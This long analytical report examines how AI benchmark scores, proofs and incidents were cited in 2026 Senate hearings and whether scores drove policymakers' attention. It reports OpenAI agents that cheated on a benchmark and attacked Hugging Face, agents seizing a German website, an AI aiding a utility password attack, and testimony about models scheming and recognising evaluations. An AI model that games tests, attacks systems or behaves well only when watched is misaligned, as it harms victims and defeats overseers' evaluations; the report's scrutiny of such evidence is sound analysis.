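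The incident arose from a benchmark run, and a score from that run would have shown mainly how well the agents cheated. The incident is also evidence of a kind that a test score cannot provide, because the victim was a real company and nobody had to argue about whether a simulated attack resembled a real one.

But incidents are hard to count. About 7 percent of the agents joined the attack, but that figure is weak evidence of how often agents do such things in ordinary work. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many of the cases. Even for this attack, access was limited. Three outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and examined about 1,300 transcripts, according to Semafor. Earlier in September, Reuters had revealed that OpenAI officials had known for weeks about another incident, in which agents took over a German website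 in May (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators they needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed from AI systems. His organisation makes the best-known chart of AI progress, yet in Liu's report of the hearing he speaks only about the incident. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, also described a case rather than citing a score. An AI system had guided an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default login details. Gaudette concluded that AI was speeding up familiar attacks more than producing new ones, a moderate claim that fits his example.

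Senators brought up China here too. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst feared that American limits would give China an advantage. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate without controls. All three were arguing about how the Chinese government would behave, a question that model scores like those that dominated the DeepSeek debate could not have settled.

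### Hobbhahn's three figures

The hearing's most specific claims about capability came from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research and had co-written the proposal for a benchmark test under the EU's AI Act. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), published that day, makes three claims under the heading "Capabilities are outpacing alignment". The first is that Claude, when asked to speed up the code that trains a small model, made it run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. The second is that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. The third is that an unreleased OpenAI model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

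The speedup comes from *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same piece of code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3×, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52×. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

In a footnote, Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. It considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with the skilled researcher. Hobbhahn used the figure in roughly this way, naming the task, saying that the model being trained was small, and comparing Claude with its predecessor. The citation is faithful, but it should have included the footnote's warning, because a senator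 could easily take "52x" to mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster.

A formula known as Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also mentions, shows why that would be a mistake. If a fraction f of the work goes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

If half of a research project consisted of work like this exercise, making that half 52 times faster would make the whole project only 1.96 times faster. If the fraction were 90 percent, the project would be only about 8.5 times faster. Other measurements of Anthropic's pace are much lower than 52, as one would expect.

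| What someone measured at Anthropic | Increase | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude's changes | 52 times | One exercise with a fixed goal |
| Code merged per engineer per day since 2024 | 8 times | Counts quantity, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates productivity |
| Output with AI compared with no AI, as 130 research staff estimated | About 4 times | Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower |
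| The company's overall AI progress, as METR estimated | About 2 times | METR published the study with heavy redactions |

The last row comes from a METR study published in November 2026, after the hearing, and news reports describe its finding differently. Newsroom America reports that AI might be doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, which more staff or chips could explain without any help from AI. Under either description, the speedup is large for a leading company, and a legislator would learn more from it than from the 52.

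### What it means for Claude to lead research

Hobbhahn's 26 percent comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September to show outsiders how fast AI is taking over the development of AI. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude rated AI's involvement on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from none to full autonomy.

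"Leads," the second-highest level, means that the AI system does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90 percent of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

Hobbhahn repeated the figure correctly but left out that no work had reached the top level, which a senator worried about AI building itself would want to know. He also left out that Anthropic had in effect asked Claude to grade Claude's part in the work. This need not have made the figure too high, since a model might underrate its own part. The rise from under 1 percent in six months is also too big for small grading errors to explain. Outsiders still cannot check the figure without the internal records, though Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures.

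The percentage also measures who does the work, while the public may take "leading" a task to mean deciding what to work on. Anthropic has some evidence about such decisions. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It then showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In a second test, on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time. A speaker who quoted only the 64 percent figure could claim that AI had better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, which the second test contradicts.

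### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. A group of 10,000 agents had found the proof using a model that was not available to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The search took about 88 hours, and translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours.

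Hobbhahn cited the result accurately, since he said that the model was unreleased and that a machine had verified the proof. The proof avoids most of the problems with GPT-4's bar exam score. It doesn't need essay markers, its result can't be inflated by comparison with February candidates, and there was no published answer for the model to memorise.

OpenAI's proof raised the old problem of contamination in a new form. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related questions for almost a year and had a breakthrough in August. They had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI started its own attempt in September after hearing rumours of solved problems. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on their Codex sessions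 or could see them. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer about training. Nothing public shows that their ideas reached the model. If some did, the proof would be just as correct, but it would be weaker evidence of what AI can discover unaided.

The official wording of the prize problem allows an outside force to push the fluid, as OpenAI's proof does, so "Resolution of Navier–Stokes" was an accurate phrase in September, though it covered less than some listeners would have assumed. Many mathematicians cared more about the version without a force. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on that version in November, with help from AI throughout.

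A proof is also not a benchmark, because it has no success rate. OpenAI had set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and a success rate would have to count all those attempts. One success is enough to answer a senator who asks whether AI can ever make an important discovery, but it doesn't show how often an AI researcher would solve the problems a laboratory faces in a normal week.

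All three figures concern capability, so they support only half of the claim that capabilities are outpacing alignment. For the other half, Hobbhahn told senators that models already "scheme", knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. Many of the best-known examples come from experiments that deliberately create a conflict or a threat of shutdown, and CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns policymakers that such findings are easy to misread. The Hugging Face attack was better evidence for his point, because nobody had designed that evaluation to provoke deception. Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could not interpret, and Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He then explained that, the year before, researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. That explanation kept his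 answer accurate, since the short reply alone would have been an exaggeration.

### Kokotajlo's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, relied least on numbers. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent, and called this a personal guess. The four grades do not fit a forecast, since there is no result to misstate, but he presented it with the right amount of doubt. Hobbhahn said that fully automated AI researchers could arrive within two years. That is compatible with Kokotajlo's estimate but harder to test, because the statement that they "could" arrive will still have been true if they have not arrived by October 2028.

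Kokotajlo said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had apparently had "reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations" and, unusually, cited this as a reason to distrust such scores. He gave no figures, so he was right to hedge. He also predicted that, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their behaviour in evaluations would soon provide "almost no evidence" about how they would behave in new situations. That goes too far. A model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well, which makes a good result less reassuring, but a bad result would remain at least as alarming.

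### The bill summaries

Congress had heard seemingly contrary evidence three months earlier. Karen Donfried, the director of the Congressional Research Service, told the House Administration Committee on 25 June 2026 that her staff had tested six language models over two years by having them write 3,000 bill summaries. Fewer than 3 percent met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to the political news service Legis1. She concluded that AI could not yet replace human expertise in legislative analysis.

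The age of the models is probably part of the reason that AI mostly failed to summarise a bill yet proved a famous theorem eleven weeks later. Legis1 does not name the six models, but tests spread over two years would have started with systems from around 2024. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Pooling old and new systems in one percentage hides any improvement among them.

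The standards explain more of the low pass rate, because a summary had to be accurate, coherent, relevant and objective at once. If a model met each standard 42 percent of the time, and the four were independent, it would meet all of them only about 3 percent of the time (0.42⁴). Real failures tend to occur together, so this is only an illustration. The summaries that failed were not necessarily useless, since an analyst might have fixed some of them with a single correction.

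The tasks also differ in how their results can be checked. Ten thousand agents can try thousands of wrong arguments, because a computer will reject every one that fails. A summary has no such checker, so if it leaves out an exception in section 14 of a bill, a person must read the bill to notice, and by then the tool has saved little time. In November, METR found the same divide between tasks a machine can check and tasks that need judgement.

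Donfried's figure is accurate as Legis1 reports it, and her caution was right for a service whose readers depend on it. But the figure was weak evidence about the AI of June 2026, and using it to dismiss Hobbhahn's figures would overstate what it shows. It also lacks a human baseline, such as the share of analysts' first drafts that pass the same review. The service plans a twelve-month comparison of five tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, in the 2027 financial year. This will provide more recent evidence, although the tools will keep changing during the test.

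### An attack on a simulated company

A machine can confirm success in hacking, as it can in mathematics. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that, in every run they completed, the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. Both models did original security research during the attacks, and the median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

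The institute reported that it had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, and an ordinary customer would meet refusals that the testers did not. It also reported that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended, and that nobody was defending the network. A real company might have staff watching for intruders, though the password attack in Monterrey suggests that some utilities depend heavily on basic precautions.

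A legislator could accurately say that the two models took over a hardened test network that no one was defending in every run they completed, with some accidental help from a setup error. "AI can now hack any company for $168" would overstate the result. Dismissing the result because of the setup error would also go too far, since starting access alone is not enough to take over a hardened network. The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

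### Bills that need a yardstick

In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). The public case for the bill relied more on incidents and expert warnings than on benchmarks. Irwin reported the announcement alongside news of the German website. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the 2023 pause letter.

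Lawmakers can cite incidents to justify a ban on superintelligence, but they need something else to define what the ban covers. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that existing agents can do harm, whereas superintelligence usually means a system that beats the best people at nearly everything. To convict someone of building one, a court would need tests and human baselines to tell whether a model met that definition.

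By early December, three other bills had a milder form of the same problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with a Republican co-sponsor, would also let CAISI set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities". Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that time.

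What would CAISI measure? OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman offered an answer on 30 November, when they proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct words in a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

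e^(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Compared with exams, perplexity takes fewer resources to measure, changes more smoothly as models improve, and can use any fresh text as the test.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This method has produced much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, but it does not necessarily make a model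 better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit while its agents became much better at hacking.

Kaplan's objection concerns construct validity and is convincing. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would be subject to any limit, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Perplexity is also an odd basis for comparing AI with people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small models of the time beat people at guessing the next piece of a text. By this measure, AI passed human ability before ChatGPT existed, so a limit would need a different reference point. Perplexity might still work as one measure among several, much as Hobbhahn and colleagues had suggested combining benchmarks for the EU.

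### Early or wrong?

By late 2026, some of the predictions that critics had called exaggerated could be checked. In October, Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were among the low ones, although he had been more bullish than most.

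| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | About $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
| Todd: the best score on FrontierMath would be 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September | Far too low |
| The *AI 2027* scenario's fastest trend, as a forum user read it: tasks of 4 hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025 | No model METR tested that year came close | Early |
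| Jack Clark of Anthropic: "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Famous theorems proved, but poor results on research judgement | Partly borne out |

The third row shows why sceptics as well as enthusiasts should be cautious. Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. When GPT-5 appeared that August, a user in a thread started by tdo called GPT-5's 25-minute result strong evidence against the scenario's fastest trend, and another pointed out that scores on a programming benchmark were also behind the scenario's schedule. Both were right about the dates. But within about six months the 50 percent horizon had risen from 2 hours 17 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every two and a half months, which was faster than the trend when they wrote.

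Todd's record is a limited test of political claims. It covers forecasts from about the spring of 2025, so it does not score those made to the Senate in 2023. Revenue measures what customers will pay, which is only loosely related to what a model can do. Still, company leaders' forecasts in this record, with the dates moved back a little, were closer to the truth than the superforecasters' forecasts. That pattern is clear enough to count against treating every bold company forecast as marketing.

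Some claims that looked stretched in 2023 had become reasonable about three years later. Microsoft's Sparks paper suggested that GPT-4 could potentially be hired as a software engineer, based on its performance on short programming puzzles. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. The puzzle results had still not been enough to support the paper's claim.

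Later AI progress does not correct a misreported test result, such as GPT-4's bar exam percentile, because a citation describes the evidence that existed when the speaker used it. A witness who drew too much from a weak test told legislators something the test did not show, even if the witness turned out to be right about the future.

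## Did the citations raise policymakers' attention?

A citation's accuracy does not determine whether lawmakers notice it. Policymakers clearly paid much more attention to AI after 2022, but it is far harder to tell whether benchmark scores contributed to the increase.

### Mentions, bills and witnesses

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tracks mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in its AI Index. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that the Index's 2024 edition counted 1,247 mentions in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) uses a new method that counts a session once, however often speakers mention AI in it. This lowered the 2023 total to 1,557, and the 2024 total was 1,889, a rise of 21 percent. Comparing the 2023 figure from the older edition with the 2024 figure from the newer one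 would wrongly show a 13 percent fall.

| What HAI counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions in legislatures, older method | 1,247 (2022) | 2,175 (2023) | +74% |
| Mentions in legislatures, one per session | 1,557 (2023) | 1,889 (2024) | +21% |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress, older count | 88 (2022) | 181 (2023) | +106% |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress, revised count | 171 (2023) | 221 (2024) | +29% |
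| Mentions in US committee reports | about 74 (2021–22) | 136 (2023–24) | +84% |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 (2022) | 131 (2023) | +628% |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 131 (2023) | 102 (2025) | −22% |

The witness figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition. Its policy chapter has no section on legislative mentions or on bills proposed in Congress, so HAI's figures for both end in 2024.

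Some of the growth in 2023 would probably have happened anyway, because members of Congress introduce more bills in the first year of each two-year Congress than in the second, and 2023 was a first year. The further rise in 2024 is more impressive because it came in a second year. The two-year cycle is also a poor explanation for a sevenfold rise in witnesses.

Policymakers' attention to AI was growing before ChatGPT existed. According to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled from the 2017–18 Congress to the 2019–20 Congress. GPT-4's exam scores could at most have sped up this rise.

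### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys can add officials' views to these counts of what legislatures did. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put the same questions to 524 elected members of county, city and township governments in spring 2022 and to 504 in May and June 2023.

| Officials' view | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
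| The government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| The government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| The government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for changes this large. If both samples were random, the standard error of the difference between the shares p₁ and p₂ would be

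√(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of officials. For support for regulation, this comes to 2.9 percentage points, so chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 points. The actual rise was 18. A bigger worry is who chose to reply, because officials alarmed by AI may have been keener to fill in a survey about it in 2023.

Two survey waves can show that opinion changed between two dates, but not whether it was already changing before the first or which of the events in between changed it. By June 2023 an official could have used ChatGPT, seen AI-generated pictures, read about GPT-4's bar exam and heard of the pause letter. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences, although they note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation.

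The officials' other answers give little sign that they were thinking about test scores. Across both waves, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 percent expected it to increase misinformation, and a model's rank on the bar exam has little bearing on either. Fifty-two percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so it seems unlikely that many of them were following benchmark results.

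### Opinion pages and news sites

Politicians can also pick up an issue from the press. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 articles that mentioned AI, 74 were really about it. Three researchers divided the 74 between them and noted whether each article's core argument concerned a short-term risk, such as biased face recognition, a long-term risk, such as human extinction, or no risk at all.

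Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people in business 15 and politicians 14. The number of articles grew quickly from January 2023, and the number about short-term risk grew most. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and most of the politicians' articles did not argue about risk.

Bruinsma and colleagues rightly call their findings preliminary. Their breakdown by type of risk adds up to 12 articles by politicians, not 14. Each researcher read a different set of articles, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk. Politicians may also have discussed AI elsewhere, such as in parliament. Still, the study supports the idea that academics did more than politicians to bring AI into Swedish public debate, and academics are more likely than most people to know about benchmark results.

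News coverage changed more abruptly. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although they describe it as tenfold in their summary.

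They then used software to label the kinds of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a crime. They drew 200 sentences with danger-related labels from before the launch and 200 from after it. Two people judged whether AI was the source of the danger in each sentence. One judged that it was in 35 percent of the sentences from before the launch and 64 percent of those from after it. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent.

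Every sentence in the sample already contained language about danger, so the two-thirds figure does not mean that two thirds of news about AI presents it as a danger. The share of all articles with any such language rose much less, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Much of the change came from sentences about particular abuses, such as fraud, and from vague references to AI's dangers. The sentences about abuses have more to do with what people could see ChatGPT doing than with exam percentiles. The sample also leaves out the New York Times and the Washington Post, which have paywalls and which congressional staff are probably more likely to read than BuzzFeed.

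### The case for the scores, and the rival explanations

All of these measures changed after ChatGPT's launch, but many other things happened in those months. One reason to think test scores contributed is that they are convenient to cite. The claim that GPT-4 beat 90 percent of bar exam candidates fits in a sentence, requires no technical knowledge and is likely to impress the many lawyers in Congress.

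Scores can also reach politicians indirectly, through documents such as the pause letter or through expert witnesses, who judge AI's progress partly by benchmarks. A score could therefore influence a hearing even if nobody quoted it there.

There are at least six other plausible causes, and some of them are hard to separate from the scores.

| Possible cause | Evidence that it reached policymakers | Link to test scores |
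|---|---|---|
| Personal use of ChatGPT | Senators described their own and their staff's prompts in May 2023 | None needed |
| Staged demonstrations | A cloned voice opened the same hearing | None needed |
| Open letters | Members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter | The letter cited GPT-4's results |
| Lobbying and company testimony | Industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings in Congress rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in 2025 | Companies choose which scores to present |
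| Competition with China | A congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in November 2024 | Weak at first, stronger after DeepSeek's R1 |
| Incidents | The Senate held a hearing after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | The agents were taking a benchmark test |

The simplest explanation for policymakers' increased attention to AI in 2023 is that people had used ChatGPT themselves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses this explanation to answer the related claim that talk of human extinction drove hype and investment in AI. It proposes that ChatGPT caused the interest and investment, which then led to more concern about extinction. Similarly, if a popular product made everyone curious about AI, legislators would have held more hearings and speakers would have quoted more benchmark scores, even if the scores persuaded no one.

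The scores could still have mattered. A senator who had enjoyed ChatGPT's song lyrics might have considered it a toy until someone mentioned the bar exam. The two causes could have reinforced each other, but the annual counts don't measure how much.

### Timing and content in two episodes

If a benchmark score raised policymakers' attention, attention should rise after the score is published, and speakers should refer to the score or to something it showed. Both could happen by coincidence, but if either is missing, that is evidence against the score having raised attention.

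OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results in March 2023, too late to explain the first jump in news coverage. That jump came around the end of November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared without any comparable list of exam results. EU member states agreed their position on general-purpose AI in early December, also before the GPT-4 results. However, the first Senate hearing on AI oversight came two months after the results, and monthly figures might show a second jump that is not visible in the annual counts.

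The content of that hearing also doesn't suggest that the results drew policymakers' attention. Nobody there mentioned the bar exam. The scores may have had an indirect influence, perhaps by helping to persuade committee staff that AI deserved a hearing, but the transcript contains no sign of it.

DeepSeek's results in January 2025 are more likely to have raised policymakers' attention. The company's low training cost had been public since December, but the alarm in Washington came only after R1 had matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Politicians talked mainly about cost, chips and export controls, but their argument depended on R1 being roughly as good as an American model, and a cheap model with mediocre scores would have alarmed them far less.

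Even in R1's case, the benchmark scores were only one reason for policymakers' attention. People could try the model for free, the fall in Nvidia's share price made news itself, and many politicians were already worried about China. If a French company had published the same scores and cost, Congress would probably have been less alarmed.

It is also unclear whether total attention rose. Congress heard fewer AI witnesses in 2025 than in 2023, so DeepSeek may have changed what members said about AI more than how often they discussed it. Test scores probably did little to start the 2023 surge in attention and probably had more influence on the direction of the debate in 2025.

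### How people in policy use benchmarks

Asking people how they use scores gives more direct evidence than timing or transcripts. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Only three worked in policy, two as research scientists and one as a senior manager, and none had the job title of legislator's aide.

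Interviewees in every field found benchmarks useful for comparing one model with another. Academic researchers often treated a higher score as a success in itself, but people who worked on products or policy usually wanted more evidence before making an important decision. One policy researcher said that policy requires understanding "absolute capabilities", whereas benchmarks are better at showing which of two models is ahead. An engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model gets 70 to 80 percent. That could be too low for a firm that needs 99 percent, or excellent if people average 60.

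A poor benchmark score could end a project, but a good score alone seldom led to a launch. A venture capitalist in the group said that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda".

Some interviewees described benchmark results affecting decisions. When Hardy and colleagues sorted passages from the transcripts by theme, they marked ten in which a result directly led to a decision, 14 in which it influenced one and two in which it had no influence. But those figures cover all the interviewees, most of whom were building or choosing models.

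Deciding whether AI deserves a hearing requires much less precision than choosing a model. A legislator can conclude that something important is happening without knowing whether GPT-4 belongs at the 90th percentile or the 62nd. So although the interviews, with very few people, suggest that scores seldom settle policy decisions, they provide little evidence about whether scores attract policymakers' attention.

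### Experiments on legislators and the public

An experiment can test whether a message caused a reaction, because researchers can choose at random who receives the message. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

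The researchers measured engagement by whether an office clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar. In an account that The Living Library excerpted, they report that stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with background information alone, and that factual information did just as well. One story was about US-China competition, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of face recognition. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), arguments about competition and ethical harm were equally engaging, regardless of party.

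This is the best available evidence that a test score could attract a legislator's attention, since a score is a kind of expert information. It is also evidence that a score is no more effective than a good story, because the two kinds of message worked equally well. Richard Blumenthal's cloned voice may have drawn as much attention to AI in the Senate as any test score could.

The 30 percent increase is relative, like Sam Altman's safety figures in 2023. If 10 of every 100 offices responded to the background email, 13 would have responded to a story. Clicking a link is also a small step, which an aide may take without telling the legislator.

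Critics of the pause letter feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms such as biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

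That is good evidence about individuals' concerns, which have no fixed limit. But a committee with time for four hearings a year cannot add one on extinction without dropping something else, and a regulator with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result does not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

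Concern about extinction may also do little to prompt action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for campaigning or policy organisations, tested messages on the public. They report that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that campaigns built around extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. If that is right, a frightening capability score may move voters less than a story about local job losses.

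### Risk, capability and laws

A test score is evidence of what an AI system can do, which listeners can treat as a danger, an opportunity or both. In 2023 senators responded to AI's abilities by discussing licences and independent testing, while in 2025 many of their colleagues responded to DeepSeek's by demanding faster development. Hearings prompted by either reaction add to the number of witnesses, so that number cannot show whether concern about risk rose or fell. Stanford HAI reports that federal policy shifted towards deregulation in 2025, though Congress still heard from 102 AI witnesses that year.

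The subjects of hearings and bills give some indication of what drew policymakers' attention. From 2017 to 2025, 113 witnesses appeared at hearings on general AI governance and 74 at hearings on national security and defence, the two largest categories. In the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Making AI policy*, the researcher Heonuk Ha groups AI bills in Congress under themes that include innovation, security, data governance and health care. Few of these themes closely match what well-known benchmarks measure. But a bill's subject is weak evidence of what inspired it, since a member impressed by an AI model's exam score might respond with a bill on health care.

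Attention is even less closely connected to legislation. Members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024, and four passed. The countries and territories in Stanford HAI's survey passed a record number of AI laws in 2022, and ChatGPT launched only a month before that year ended. The number fell to 30 in 2023, the year mentions jumped, and rose to 40 in 2024. Laws take time to pass, so some of the attention in 2023 may have led to laws later.

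Countries that discuss AI more tend to pass more AI laws, with some large exceptions. From 2016 to 2024, Ireland had the third-highest number of mentions of AI but was not among the 15 places with the most AI laws, perhaps partly because it relies on EU legislation. Belgium, Portugal and Russia passed many more AI laws than their level of debate would suggest.

American states have passed far more AI laws than Congress, with 49 in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025 by HAI's count. The institute includes any law whose final text contains "artificial intelligence", such as a $1.26 billion technology package in Massachusetts, of which $25 million was for AI and machine learning. Hatz and colleagues cite a different tally, with only 14 state laws in 2023. A speaker could make the states look active or slow by choosing between the two numbers.

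### A study that could isolate the effect of a score

Researchers could adapt the experiment on state legislators to measure the effect of a cited score. They would send every office the same briefing on AI, except for one paragraph that varies at random:

| Version | What the paragraph tells the office |
|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing about what AI can do |
| Words only | AI agents can now complete long programming tasks |
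| Bare number | AI agents can now complete programming tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours |
| Number with conditions | AI agents complete about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours |

If more offices responded to the bare number than to the words alone, the number itself would have had an effect. If adding the conditions then reduced the response, speakers would have a motive for leaving them out. The researchers should send every office the full conditions afterwards, because the bare number is misleading.

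The study would need many offices. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between response rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, each version must go to about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

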